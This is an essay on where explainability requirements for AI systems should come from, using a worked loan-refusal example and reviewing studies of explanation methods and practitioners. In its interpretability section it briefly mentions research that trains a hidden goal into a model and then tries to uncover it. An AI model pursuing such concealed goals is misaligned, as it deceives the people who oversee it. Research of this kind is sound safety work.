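# Where explainability requirements should come from: the people who need explanations or the explanations AI models can produce

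## What an explainability requirement is and where it can come from

Explainability is a software system's ability to make itself, or part of itself, understandable to people. An explainability requirement states what the system must make understandable, to whom, in what situation and to what standard. Much of the interest in explainability comes from machine learning, where an algorithm fits the decision rule to data and even the developers may be unable to say why the system decided a given case as it did. Developers can derive requirements by finding out what people need to understand, or by looking at the explanations that existing models and methods produce and working out who could use them.

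### A refused loan

Take a lender that decides on loans with a small model:

Score = 0.04 × income − 0.05 × debt + 0.1 × years in the job

Income and debt are in thousands of euros, and the lender approves applicants who score 1.5 or more. One applicant has an income of 30, a debt of 12 and two years in her job. Her score is 1.2 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, so the lender refuses her. Real credit models usually have more inputs and a more complicated form, but anyone can check an explanation of this one with a calculator.

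At least four people might ask different questions about the refusal. The applicant wants to know what counted against her and what she could change before she applies again. The loan officer has to stand by the refusal or send the case to a colleague, and then defend that choice to the applicant, so the officer needs reasons to compare with the file. The developer treats the refusal as one test case among thousands and wants to know whether the weights behave sensibly across all of them or whether 0.8 is the result of a bug. A regulator will care less about this applicant than about whether the model turns away some groups more than others (rewarding years in the job disadvantages young applicants, for instance) and whether the lender can show that it followed the law. The applicant and the loan officer are asking about one decision, while the developer and the regulator are asking about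 the whole model. *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (2019) reports the same split from an interview with a data scientist, who distinguished explaining what a model has learned from explaining its individual predictions.

Anyone with an interest in how a system is explained is a stakeholder in its explainability. In *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018) sort stakeholders into four communities by what they want explanations for. Developers build applications and want to test and debug them. Theorists want to understand how AI works, especially neural networks. Ethicists, a broad group that includes lawyers, journalists and policy-makers, want assurance that a system is fair and accountable. Users need explanations to decide how to act on an output, or to justify how they acted. The lender's developer belongs to the first group, and the regulator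 fits best among the ethicists. Theorists have no stake here, because they already understand how a formula with three terms works.

Preece and colleagues' categories put both the loan officer and the applicant among the users. In their example of an insurer, the staff who operate the tool, the company's director and the clients all count as users. This grouping doesn't suit the loan case well, because the officer uses the score to make a decision that affects the applicant. They partly concede the point in a footnote, where people subject to a decision may side with users or ethicists depending on how much power they feel they have. *Exploring Explainability* (Chazette, Brunotte and Speith, 2021) adopts a division from earlier work that fits better. It has users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators, and it lists loan applicants among the affected parties.

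The four communities still help show why different people want explanations. Preece and colleagues borrow a distinction from software engineering between verification, which means checking whether engineers built the system right, and validation, which means checking whether they built the right system. They suggest, "at risk of overgeneralising", that developers and theorists lean towards verification, and users and ethicists towards validation.

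### Two definitions

People often ask for explainability without defining it. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) reviews 105 studies and finds a definition in only 56, even counting implicit ones. *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* (Köhl, Baum and colleagues, 2019) had already observed that it is often unclear what people mean when they ask for explainability. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) says explainability requirements entered the software engineering literature with that 2019 paper.

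Köhl and colleagues proposed a template for explainability requirements. Its blanks are the system S, the target group G that has to understand something, the context C that the group is in, the explanandum X (the thing that needs explaining) and the aspect Y of X that the group has to understand. The template is based on a definition of explanation. An explanation of X is something that makes any representative member of G understand X with respect to Y when that person processes it in C. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) presents this definition alongside later competing ones.

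Chazette and colleagues revised this definition after a review of 229 papers and a workshop with philosophers and psychologists. In their version, S is explainable to an addressee A in a context C with respect to an aspect X of S if and only if some entity E gives A a body of information I that enables A to understand X. They call E the explainer and I the explanation. X and E mean different things in the two definitions, so it helps to fill them in side by side.

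| Blank | Köhl and colleagues | Chazette and colleagues | The refused loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | S | S | The lender's scoring system |
| Who has to understand | Target group G | Addressee A | Refused applicants with no training in credit scoring; for A, this applicant |
| Situation | Context C | Context C | At home with the refusal letter, before deciding whether to reapply |
| What they have to understand | Aspect Y of explanandum X | Aspect X | The refusal, and in particular what kept the score below 1.5 |
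| Who or what explains | No blank in the template | Explainer E | The software that writes the letter, or the loan officer |
| What the explainer passes on | No blank in the template | Information I | The score of 0.8, the threshold of 1.5 and a change that would have brought approval |

The stated reason for the revision is that Köhl and colleagues tie explainability to having access to explanations, which "leaves open what exactly is to be explained". This criticism of the template is a little unfair, since X and Y are there to be filled in. Chazette and colleagues add a list of things that can fill the blank: the system in general, its reasoning, its inner logic, the internals of its model, its intention, its behaviour, its decision, its performance, or its knowledge about the user or the world. The list helps separate different questions in the loan case. "Why did you refuse me?" is about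 a decision, while "How often do you wrongly refuse people like me?" is about performance, and answering one does not answer the other.

The explainer is not wholly new either. Leue and colleagues show that the fuller 2019 definition of an explainable system already contains a "means M" able to produce the explanation. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (Bohlender and Köhl, 2019), a forerunner of that definition, had allowed the means to be the system itself, another system or a human expert. The 2021 version is therefore a modest, practical repair. A lender could fill in every blank of the 2019 template and still have nobody responsible for telling the applicant anything, whereas the 2021 version requires the lender to name the explainer and the contents of the explanation.

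Naming the explainer raises the further question of whether a system counts as explainable if a person has to explain its output. *Explainable software systems* (Chazette, Brunotte and Speith, 2022) gives the example of a hospital diagnosis system whose findings a patient cannot interpret, so a physician explains them. On a broad reading of the definition, the system is explainable to the patient, with the physician as a go-between. For their own work, Chazette, Brunotte and Speith prefer a narrower reading, on which the system has to explain itself directly to its intended addressee. The loan officer is in the physician's position. A screen of coefficients that only the officer can read might satisfy the broad reading but would fail the narrow one, so a requirement meant to benefit the applicant should specify which reading the lender intends.

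The older definition, from 2019, is easier to use when a requirement must cover many people, such as a lender's thousands of applicants, because it refers to any representative member of a group. Bohlender and Köhl explain that such a person has the background knowledge and abilities typical of the group, so one driver who cannot read a map does not disqualify the map as an explanation for drivers. The 2021 definition refers to a single addressee, so the engineer must generalise to the group.

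### From a need to a non-functional requirement

Software engineers separate functional requirements, which state what a system does, from non-functional ones, which Chazette and colleagues describe as attributes of a system or constraints on it. "Compute the score and compare it with 1.5" is a functional requirement. "Refused applicants can understand why" is non-functional because it describes a quality, like security or usability, without specifying which function will provide it. The lender could meet this requirement by sending a better letter, training its officers to explain scores over the telephone, or limiting the model to three inputs. In *Explainability as a non-functional requirement*, Chazette and Schneider (2020) therefore treat explanations as the way to put explainability into practice, and distinguish them from the understanding they may or may not produce.

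Classifying explainability as a quality aspect matters because improving one quality can harm another. Chazette and colleagues list 57 other quality aspects that explainability can affect, some of them negatively. For example, explanations can reveal trade secrets or help people game the system. An applicant who learns that each year in the job adds 0.1 to their score has a reason to overstate how long they have worked there.

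Habiba, Bogner and Wagner (2024), in *Towards Explainability as a Functional Requirement*, disagree and want explainability treated as an essential function. Part of this disagreement seems to be about timing. Explainability is only a quality until the lender decides that every refusal letter will state what would have led to approval. Printing that statement is then a function like any other.

The applicant has a need, not a requirement of either kind. In *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs*, Burgath, Vahlhaus and colleagues (2026) define an explanation need as a user's wish for clarification and an explainability requirement as a description of what the system has to provide. Users seldom express their needs in a form that developers could build to. According to *Automatic Generation of Explainability Requirements and Software Explanations From User Reviews*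 (2025), needs often come as complaints or vague remarks. *Developing and Refining a Multidimensional Taxonomy of Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2026) treats a need as a gap in knowledge that a user may express outright or show only through confusion or surprise. The applicant might write "Why did you turn me down?" or "I have never missed a payment in my life", which contains no question but points to the same gap.

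The applicant may also need explanations of things outside the model. In *Peeking Outside the Black-Box*, Droste, Deters and colleagues identify three kinds of need that research on explaining AI tends to miss: how the system handles personal data, how to operate it, and what its specialist terms mean. The applicant may want to know who sees her salary, where on the website she can contest the decision, or whether "debt" includes her student loan.

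Whoever turns the complaint into a requirement has to settle many details that the applicant never mentioned. Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *From Quality Properties to Practice*, say that a requirement must capture who needs the explanation, in which context, in what form, at what level of detail and with what criteria for checking it. Developers need enough of this detail to test the result, but too much may make it impossible to build. For the loan, a first attempt might read: "When the lender refuses an application, the letter must state the score, the threshold and at least one change in income, debt or time in the job that would have led to approval, in words that nine out of ten applicants in a trial can repeat correctly."

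That sentence is only one possible response to the complaint. Obaidi and colleagues distinguish three responses to a need for explanation: a direct reply to the user, an explanation inside the application, and a change to the system that prevents the need. As an example of the third, the lender might put the formula next to the application form so that the applicant knows her score before she applies.

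### What kinds of explanation there are

An explanation method is a procedure for explaining a model or one of its decisions, and the explanation it produces is an explanation output. Six kinds of output come up repeatedly.

- Feature attributions give each input a number for its share in a decision. SHAP and LIME are the best-known methods, and for images the numbers usually appear as a heat map over the picture, called a saliency map.
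- Counterfactual explanations state what would have had to be different for the model to decide otherwise. With an income of 47.5 and everything else unchanged, the applicant would have scored exactly 1.5.
- Rules are if-then statements that reproduce the model's decisions, either everywhere or for some range of cases. One that holds for the loan model: an applicant with an income of 32 or less and no more than two years in the job gets a refusal, whatever the debt.
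- Examples show similar cases and how they came out. The lender might show the applicant somebody with the same two years in the job, an income of 45 and a debt of 8, who scored 1.6 and got the loan.
- Concepts inside a network are patterns in a neural network's internal activity that researchers match to ideas a person would recognise, such as "unstable employment". The loan formula has no interior to search, so this kind would matter only if the lender replaced it with a network.
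- Reasons that a language model writes are ordinary prose. The language model may be justifying a decision of its own, or putting another model's output into words.

Preece and colleagues recall that the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which worked from hand-written symbolic knowledge, could easily produce traces of their reasoning. Developers often found these traces hard to interpret, and end-users understood little of them.

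Any of these outputs can be clear and welcome but wrong. Suppose the letter said that the lender refused the applicant because of her debt and would have approved her had she paid it off. She would understand this at once and might act on it. But with no debt she would score 1.4, and the lender would still refuse her unless she also had one more year in the job. The letter therefore fails on faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation matches how the model reached its result.

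Bohlender and Köhl build this into their account by separating information, which cannot be false, from the representation that carries it, which can misrepresent. This lets them tell faithful explanations from made-up stories. They add that a person who merely feels that she understands does not yet understand. The later definitions include this point only implicitly, in the word "understand", where it is easy to miss. Chazette and colleagues propose measuring understanding with questionnaires and usability tests, but a questionnaire would expose the false letter only if the person who wrote the questions had already worked out the right answer.

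Leue and colleagues therefore include correctness in their definition. The information must be provably correct, which for them means that it follows from provably correct models of the system and its surroundings. The loan formula can meet that standard. It is much harder to see how a large neural network could, because its only exact description is its weights, and nobody can read the reason for a refusal from those. For such models, faithfulness comes in degrees and has to be tested. When a method explains a decision by fitting a simpler model around it, as LIME does, Preece and colleagues ask developers to tell users clearly that the explanation is an approximation.

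### Two places to start

The needs-first approach begins with what stakeholders have to understand and then looks for explanations that provide that understanding. Requirements can come from published research, from the law and regulators' guidance, or from the stakeholders themselves. Developers take literature-based requirements from studies of other systems and other people. Elicitation means getting requirements from the stakeholders by asking them, watching them work and reading what they have written. *Can Requirements Engineering Support Explainable Artificial Intelligence?* (Habiba, Bogner and Wagner, 2022) describes a five-step process in which the requirements engineer identifies the stakeholders, elicits and documents what they require and why, establishes a shared vocabulary, negotiates and validates the requirements, and classifies them by stakeholder. The process addresses what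 the technology can do mainly in the fourth step, which covers what happens if an explanation turns out to be impossible.

The outputs-first approach means starting with the explanations that models and methods can produce and then working out whom they serve. Its sources are the model itself, toolkits for methods such as SHAP and LIME, and trial runs that show what the outputs look like for real cases. Preece and colleagues take this approach towards the end of their paper, where they go through types of explanation and ask which community could use each one. They consider saliency maps immediately valuable to developers and theorists, with some caveats about reliability, and examples especially suited to users and ethicists.

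In the loan case, a needs-first team would start from the applicant's letter of complaint, while an outputs-first team would run several explanation methods on her application and examine the results. Both might arrive at the same counterfactual. The teams take different next steps when none of the available outputs meets the need. The needs-first team looks for another method or a different model, while the outputs-first team looks for another audience or promises this one less.

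## Deciding where to start: the arguments for each side

Most published arguments favour starting from what people need, while most machine learning research on explanations starts with a new method. The needs-first argument is therefore partly a complaint about how researchers spend their time. The best reasons for starting from the explanations models can produce come largely from researchers who were defending something else, such as curiosity or quick experiments.

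### Why start from needs

The needs-first argument starts from the premise that an explanation always serves somebody's purpose. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, take this from psychology and philosophy, where researchers treat explaining as a kind of conversation between two people. Someone who asks why a thing happened usually has an alternative in mind. In the paper's example, Mr Jones opens a window because he is hot. That explanation doesn't help a person wondering why he didn't turn on the air conditioning, since the heat would explain either choice.

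The refused loan applicant could have either of two alternatives in mind, and the same formula gives a different answer for each. If she wants to know why the lender refused her instead of approving her, the answer concerns the 0.7 points by which she missed the threshold. But she may be asking why the lender approved her colleague, who has the same two years in the job, an income of 45 and a debt of 8. Then the answer is that the colleague's higher income was worth 0.6 points and the smaller debt another 0.2.

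The quality of an explanation depends on its purpose. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) describes explanations that are correct but useless. A counterfactual explanation can match the model perfectly but require someone to change their age. A saliency map can correctly highlight a lesion that the radiologist has already found in a mammogram but add nothing about the diagnosis or what to do next. Purposes can also conflict. An auditor may care most that explanations are robust, while a developer who is debugging may care most that they are quick to compute.

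The remaining premise is that researchers who build a method without a purpose end up judging it by measures that nobody has linked to how the method will be used. Faithfulness is the main example. Researchers have proposed several tests of whether saliency maps are faithful: one randomises the model's weights to see whether the map changes, another alters the inputs that the map marks as important to see how the model's output changes, and a third retrains the model without those inputs. A method can pass one test and fail another, and without a purpose researchers cannot decide which result matters.

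The first two premises are hard to deny. The premise about measures is an empirical claim about the field. Much of the argument depends on it, because a measure chosen without a purpose in mind could still happen to correlate with usefulness.

A case from industry shows that a team can miss what users need if it only improves the explanations it already has. In The Gradient's *Towards Human-Centered Explainable AI*, the researcher Upol Ehsan describes a company whose AI system helped security analysts find forgotten open ports in their firewalls. The system was accurate and explained its decisions, but almost nobody used it. The company hired Ehsan because it believed the system needed better explanations. After interviewing, surveying and observing the people involved, Ehsan concluded that the analysts ignored the system because they would take the blame if it was wrong. They wanted to see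 what colleagues had done with similar recommendations, and why. Once the team added this information, use of the system rose sharply.

Ehsan gives no figures, and a consultant's account of a successful project is weak evidence for a general rule. Still, no explanation method would have given the analysts what they wanted, because they wanted information about their colleagues, which the model didn't contain.

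### How the argument developed

Miller and colleagues worried that AI researchers were designing explanations for themselves. They subtitled their paper "Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum", after a book by Alan Cooper, who blamed badly designed software on programmers doing the same. They quickly checked the 23 articles on the reading list of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI, setting aside one survey from cognitive science and judging 17 of the rest to be on topic. Eleven of the 17 cited no research on how people explain things, and only one based its algorithm on such research. Four evaluated their results with data from human behavioural studies.

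Miller and colleagues call their scan of papers "merely illustrative", which is fair. The original LIME paper scored zero for its use of social science, but they praise it because its creators ran their own experiments with people. They don't ask for human experiments in every paper, and they accept cheaper substitutes as a valid way to evaluate methods, especially early on.

Their remedy was to build explanation methods on what psychologists and philosophers know about explanation in general. But they also report, in their summary of the research, that people prefer simple explanations even over more likely ones. A method designed around that preference could produce something like the false letter about the applicant's debt. Moshkovitz and colleagues avoid the problem by asking whether people do a task better with the explanation, regardless of whether they find it plausible or satisfying.

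Gerlings, Shollo and Constantiou (2020) reviewed 64 papers in *Reviewing the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI)*, which came between the two, and repeated the criticism about inmates. Even after excluding papers that presented a method without discussing why anyone needed it, they found few that considered what might stop stakeholders from understanding the output. They called for research on how stakeholders' needs differ, which goes beyond Miller and colleagues' interest in people generally.

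By 2026 the demand had become even more specific. Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to say what a person will do with an explanation and who has the authority to do it. For example, a developer may be able to retrain the model, while a doctor who sees the same explanation can only overrule the model's output. They propose a five-item checklist for papers: a precise definition of the goal, claims that an experiment could refute, a test of faithfulness, a concrete use, and an evaluation with people in the intended setting.

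### Two studies of how researchers work

Moshkovitz and colleagues ran two studies to support their argument. In the larger one, they searched the abstracts of papers from six recent editions of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the main machine learning conferences, for words such as "explainable" and "interpretability". They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to select the 617 papers that primarily claimed to study explainability and answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each one claimed. By the model's count, 77% proposed a new method as their main contribution and 11% gave a formal definition of what explainability or interpretability involves. Only 11% included a user study, while 56% claimed to test faithfulness.

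This fits the claim about untethered measures, but the coding is less reliable than the sample size suggests. The researchers checked only 25 answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88%), so the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 96%. The observed error rate of 12% is also slightly larger than the share of papers with user studies. That share varies little between conferences, from 9% to 11%, but a language model that made the same mistakes everywhere would produce equally steady figures.

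A bigger problem is that the sample mixes different kinds of papers. Only a quarter were mainly about explaining black-box models after the fact, the main target of the criticism. Half mainly concerned models that are interpretable by construction, and 19% concerned mechanistic interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside neural networks (a paper could fall under more than one heading). Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt basic research on internals from their argument, yet those papers count towards the 77% and the 11%. Separate figures for the papers they are criticising would have been more convincing.

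Other counts are also low, though the proportion depends heavily on what counts as an explainability paper. Applying the same procedure to related papers from two 2025 conferences on computer vision and language processing turned up user studies in 19% and 20% of them. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers containing keywords related to explainability, and found human studies in only 128, or 0.7%. Such a broad search probably included many papers that only touch on the subject, so 0.7% likely understates the proportion.

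In the other study, Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 43 people with experience with explainability to describe a recent project. Nine had used only interpretable models, so the main results cover the remaining 34.

| What the 34 respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Chose the method because it was easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% |
| Chose it because it was popular | 47.1% |
| Chose it because rigorous research backed it | 29.4% |
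| Did not know how to check the quality of the explanations | 44.1% |
| Found it hard to understand the results or explain them to end users | 44.1% |
| Said the explanations helped significantly | 44.1% |
| Said the explanations helped moderately | 32.4% |

Twenty-six people found the explanations at least moderately helpful and 15 couldn't check their quality, so at least seven of the 34 were in both groups. Some of those seven may have been right to find the explanations helpful. A developer who finds a real bug by looking at a feature attribution has benefited from it, even if it scores poorly on a faithfulness test. Others may have been pleased with explanations that were wrong, and Moshkovitz and colleagues mention earlier research in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood and misused. They also concede that people who found explanations useful may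 have been more willing to answer the survey. About 70% of the respondents were academics and only six worked in industry, so the survey is better evidence about research projects than about commercial products.

### Why start from outputs

The simplest argument for starting from outputs is that a lender can only give applicants explanations that somebody knows how to produce. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to build many modern models, including large language models, to be interpretable by design, so methods applied afterwards are often the only option. A team that begins by collecting needs may end up with requirements that no method can meet, whereas a team that first runs the available methods learns early on what is possible and what it requires.

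However, the possible explanations depend on the model, and the team may still be able to choose the model. *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) reports that a practitioner whose application faced regulatory constraints preferred an interpretable model to explainability techniques. A lender that trains a neural network and then checks which explanations LIME can produce for it has already given up the option of using an interpretable model. The argument from feasibility is strongest for teams that have to explain a model they can't replace.

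People also judge what they can see better than what they have to imagine, and they often struggle to name their needs. Miller and colleagues admit it may be hard to get people to state the alternative they have in mind when they ask a question. It would be easier to show the applicant two versions of the refusal letter and watch what she does with each. Sporsem and colleagues, who followed a hospital project, similarly recommend prototypes and observation. This is a good reason to show people outputs early, although the false letter about debt might win such a comparison.

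Some needs for explanation arise only after somebody has looked inside the model. Suppose the lender replaced its formula with a neural network, and a researcher discovered that the network had learned to recognise applicants who had recently moved house. No applicant would have thought to ask about that, but applicants and the regulator might have many questions once they knew.

*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) makes a version of this argument with a story about Galileo. He improved the newly invented spyglass and showed the Venetian Senate that it could pick out ships fifty miles away, and the senators doubled his salary. Then he pointed it at the sky, where there was nothing of practical use to see, and found the moons of Jupiter. David Bau, who runs a research lab in the field, thinks researchers should study AI models out of the same curiosity, because they are a second example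 of intelligence that people can take apart.

There are more modest examples from language models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, discusses sparse autoencoders, which are tools that break a network's internal activity into many separate patterns, only a few of them active at once. Researchers have used them to find that models internally represent which people and things they can recall facts about, and to extract a hidden goal from a model. The team is otherwise rather disappointed with sparse autoencoders, which makes its praise for them as tools for discovery more credible.

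The last argument comes from the history of deep learning, where engineers found architectures and algorithms that worked before anybody had a theory of why. Perhaps explainability will develop the same way, and researchers should keep inventing methods until some work. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, because predictions became measurably better. Explainability research has no such signal, so they expect more methods to add to the confusion.

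Their reply is convincing, and they could have taken it further. Deep learning advanced faster than the theory behind it, but researchers already knew what they were trying to achieve. Those who trained image classifiers, for example, wanted correct labels. The precedent is therefore a reason to build explanation methods without a theory, but not without a goal.

The DeepMind team's experience supports this. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how accurately they reconstructed a network's activity with a given number of active patterns. The error fell, but the team couldn't tell how useful the improvement was. It learned much more by testing the autoencoders on specific tasks. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built on them would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was largely false.

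But tasks like these don't have to come from users. In another task the team recommends, some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to discover it. So a field can create its own measure of progress without first asking stakeholders what they need. Mechanistic interpretability hasn't yet done this very thoroughly. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes it as still largely a qualitative science that relies on human judgement.

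Moshkovitz and colleagues have a weaker answer to the objection that inventing methods brings quick, practical insights while foundations may take years. They call neglecting foundations shortsighted and predict that foundational work will bring larger advances in the long run. They may be right, but they offer no evidence, and most of their respondents had found the existing methods helpful.

### Does research on internals need a purpose?

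Moshkovitz and colleagues criticise methods that are presented as useful to stakeholders, but exempt research on model internals whose main goal is to understand deep learning. The exemption is sensible in principle, since researchers studying how networks represent language shouldn't have to interview loan applicants first. But the boundary is hard to draw in practice. Their examples of bad practice include sparse autoencoders, because the "concepts" are undefined, the meaning of the settings is unexplained, and simpler techniques are better at steering models. Sparse autoencoders are also a standard tool for research on internals, and a single paper can easily present one as both basic science and a means of making AI safer.

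Even pure research may need a purpose. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), there is no single correct explanation of a neural network. Researchers choose what to explain and what sort of explanation to accept, and the right choice depends on the purpose of the research. The paper recommends comparing each finding with what the same method finds in a control, such as a network with randomised weights. If the method finds an equally neat "unstable employment" concept there, the original finding is weak evidence of what the trained network learned.

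Galileo had a purpose of this kind too. A reader objected to Bau's story, saying that Galileo had long been wrestling with the great scientific questions of his day and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and revised the post to say more about Copernicus. The example still supports research that no user has asked for, but it doesn't support looking at things at random.

Researchers disagree about how soon curiosity-driven research should produce something testable. The DeepMind team suggests exploring freely for a fixed period, typically about two weeks, and then trying to show that the insight helps with some objective task. It says Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic is unusually good at exploratory research and finds such tasks useful mainly as a final check. One commenter on the DeepMind post thinks such planning drives people away from important discoveries, and asks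 readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict what their theories would be good for. The team grants that the commenter might be right and wants some researchers to work without such planning, though fewer than do now.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) adds a reason not to fix the question too firmly in advance. It points out that neuroscientists spent decades breaking broad questions about the brain into more precise ones, and proposes that findings about networks should likewise lead researchers to revise their questions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) counts scientific curiosity among the reasons to study internals, but it also reports calls for falsifiable and reproducible claims. These arguments support exempting basic research from having to serve a stakeholder, but it still needs a question and some way of finding out that the answer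 is wrong.

### Purpose first in logic, work in any order

The two starting points are easier to reconcile than they appear, because Moshkovitz and colleagues allow work to begin at any point, provided that the purpose, properties, test and use fit together in the end. They describe the order of their questions as "a logical dependency rather than a research workflow". A sensible choice of test depends on what property it should detect, and the choice of property depends on what the explanation is for. But a researcher may still start with an interesting output or a property that seems desirable.

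Suppose the lender's developer starts with an output, the comparison showing that income accounted for 0.6 of the difference between two applicants and debt for 0.2. The loan officer could use it to check whether the lender treats similar people consistently. It doesn't suit the applicant, because it reveals another customer's finances and doesn't tell her the smallest change that would have led to approval. The developer could then test whether loan officers who see such comparisons catch more mistaken refusals than those who don't. Starting from an output has led the developer to a purpose, though the test could still show that the comparison is useless.

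Ehsan describes a similar process over several years of research, in which techniques for generating explanations "co-evolve" with knowledge of the people using them. Each improvement in the technology gave a clearer picture of the user, which shaped what the researchers built next.

A team that starts from an output may pick whatever purpose makes that output look good. The DeepMind team allows researchers to choose a task to suit insights they already have. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that its own framework doesn't prevent people from choosing a task on which their favourite explanation does best. Choosing the purpose late seems acceptable as long as the team then tests the explanation on people or cases that played no part in the choice. In the loan example, that would mean new officers and new files.

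### A research programme, a product and a legal duty

How much the starting point matters depends on what the team has to deliver. Starting from the explanations models can produce is least risky for a research programme, especially one studying model internals, because if the work fails, the programme loses time but can change its question. Researchers who intend their method for a particular group, such as doctors, have much less excuse for considering that group's needs last.

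A company with a product already has users, and their requests usually prompt its work on explainability. Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024) interviewed 14 machine learning practitioners at 11 companies, nine of them German, for *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* They asked what creates the need for explainability and what the practitioners do about it.

| Where the need came from | What practitioners said they did |
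|---|---|
| Clients and business decisions | Meetings to clarify expectations, plots, rules and "what if" explanations |
| Law and regulation | SHAP, LIME, figures and statistics, rules, a pilot test |
| Ethics and safety | Translation into plain language, visualisations |
| Risk | Visualisations, pilot tests |
| Internal standards and data scientists' own needs | Mostly SHAP |

The requests for explanations therefore come from people and rules, as a needs-first approach would have it, but practitioners often respond with whatever methods are available. They tended to use methods like SHAP and LIME for technical colleagues, but had no standard practice for end users and decided case by case. One data scientist said these decisions depended on feasibility and usability. Ten of the 14 practitioners named communication with non-technical people as a challenge, and seven named the lack of standard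 approaches.

Some needs also conflict with the firm's interests. One practitioner described a system for detecting car insurance fraud, where a detailed explanation of why a claim looked fraudulent could teach fraudsters how to avoid detection. The insurer has to decide how much to reveal by weighing an honest customer's need for an explanation against its own need to prevent fraud. It can do that before generating any explanations, and running more explanation methods wouldn't settle the question.

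Habiba and colleagues found their participants through personal contacts and referrals, and they spoke to people who build systems, so their study lacks end users' views. Other interviews give a similar picture, though. *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* draws on 42 interviews, in which only one practitioner reported using explainability techniques in production to increase trustworthiness. Several distrusted the tools because the explanations didn't always make sense, and found that the explanations seemed to get worse as models grew more complicated. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025), industry practitioners and academics who work with language processing also expressed low satisfaction with current methods.

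Telling these firms to start from needs won't help much unless somebody shows them how. *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (2026) reports on eight practitioners at the lorry manufacturer Daimler Truck who applied standard requirements methods to a realistic scenario. It finds that practitioners get little support for working explainability into their requirements. For a product, the most defensible course is to begin with a decision a user has to make and show that user a rough explanation soon afterwards.

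The case for starting from outputs is weakest when the law requires an explanation, because a company can't work out from a list of SHAP values what it owes or to whom. Four of the practitioners whom Habiba and colleagues interviewed named law or regulation as the source of the need. Those who used SHAP, LIME and similar tools to meet this need said that people unfamiliar with the tools might still struggle to follow the explanations. A company could therefore have an explanation on file for every decision and still not have given anyone the explanation it owed them. It also needs to read the law early, because its legal duty may affect which model it can use, and changing the model is much cheaper before training than after a complaint.

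## Compiling requirements from published research

A team that wants to start from people's needs can begin with the years of published research on what people want from explanations. A lender, for example, can review this research and compile a list of literature-based requirements before it interviews anyone.

### From a search to a list

The work starts with a question narrow enough to search for. The lender should ask what people need to understand after an automated system has turned them down for credit, even if few studies answer exactly that. A broader question, such as "What makes a good explanation?", would bring up thousands of papers, many about robots or medical scans.

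The choice of search words then determines what can turn up. Umm-e-Habiba, Haug and colleagues (2024), in *How Mature is Requirements Engineering for AI-based Systems?*, searched for titles that contained "requirement" or "requirements" together with a term such as "AI" or "machine learning". They got 1,790 results, or 795 without duplicates. Three researchers independently screened these against written criteria and settled their disagreements by discussion, which left 93 papers. Following up references brought the total to 126. This step can find papers whose titles use another word for requirements. *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, by Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), contains probably the most useful catalogue for the lender, but a search for titles with "requirement" in them would miss it.

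The team goes through each paper that passed the screening and copies out every statement that someone needs to understand something. It should keep the original wording and record whose need it is and what the evidence is, so that anyone reading the spreadsheet can tell an author's opinion from a set of interviews with borrowers. Two people should do this separately. When Umm-e-Habiba and colleagues checked their extraction on five papers, they agreed on 17 of 20 answers.

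Next the team merges terms that seem synonymous, which shortens the list but can erase distinctions. For example, trust is a person's attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the system. A lender that merged the two could meet the resulting requirement by persuading applicants to trust a bad model.

Finally, the team assigns each need to a stakeholder group and checks whether it applies to the system. For a loan formula with three terms, for example, the team can remove an entry about gaining scientific insight, because the formula would provide little.

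### How an explanation satisfies an interest

A list of needs doesn't show how an explanation would meet any of them. Langer and colleagues therefore propose a model of the steps in between. They call the needs "desiderata", a term that covers people's interests, goals, expectations, needs and demands. In the loan case, the steps look like this:

1. An explanation method provides explanatory information. The lender's software works out that an income of 47.5 would have led to approval and prints this in the letter.
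2. The information helps the applicant understand something. She learns that her income was too low, given her debt and her time in the job. How much she takes in depends on what she already knows, and on whether she is under stress or in a hurry.
3. Her understanding affects whether an interest of hers is satisfied, such as being able to judge whether the refusal was fair. How much understanding this takes depends on the context, including what is at stake and whether the decision went against her.

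The effect of an explanation can depend heavily on context. Langer and colleagues cite a study in which explanations changed how fair people thought an outcome was only if the outcome was not what they had expected. An applicant who expected approval and got it may have little use for an explanation.

Satisfying an interest can mean two things in this model. An interest in fairness is *substantially* satisfied if the system is fair, and *epistemically* satisfied if the person can judge how fair it is. Explanations mostly help with epistemic satisfaction. If the applicant learns that the formula rewards years in the job, she can better assess how it treats young people, but the explanation doesn't change how it treats them.

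This distinction lets the lender use the model to work backwards from an unsatisfied interest to the reason an explanation failed. If applicants have understood the formula and still consider it unfair, a better letter won't help and the lender has to look at the formula. If they haven't understood it, the wording may be at fault, or the method may be unable to produce the information they need.

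Helping people understand a system can also work against what the company wants. In an earlier experiment, Langer and others gave participants extra information about an automated system for selecting job candidates. The participants found the system more transparent but less acceptable.

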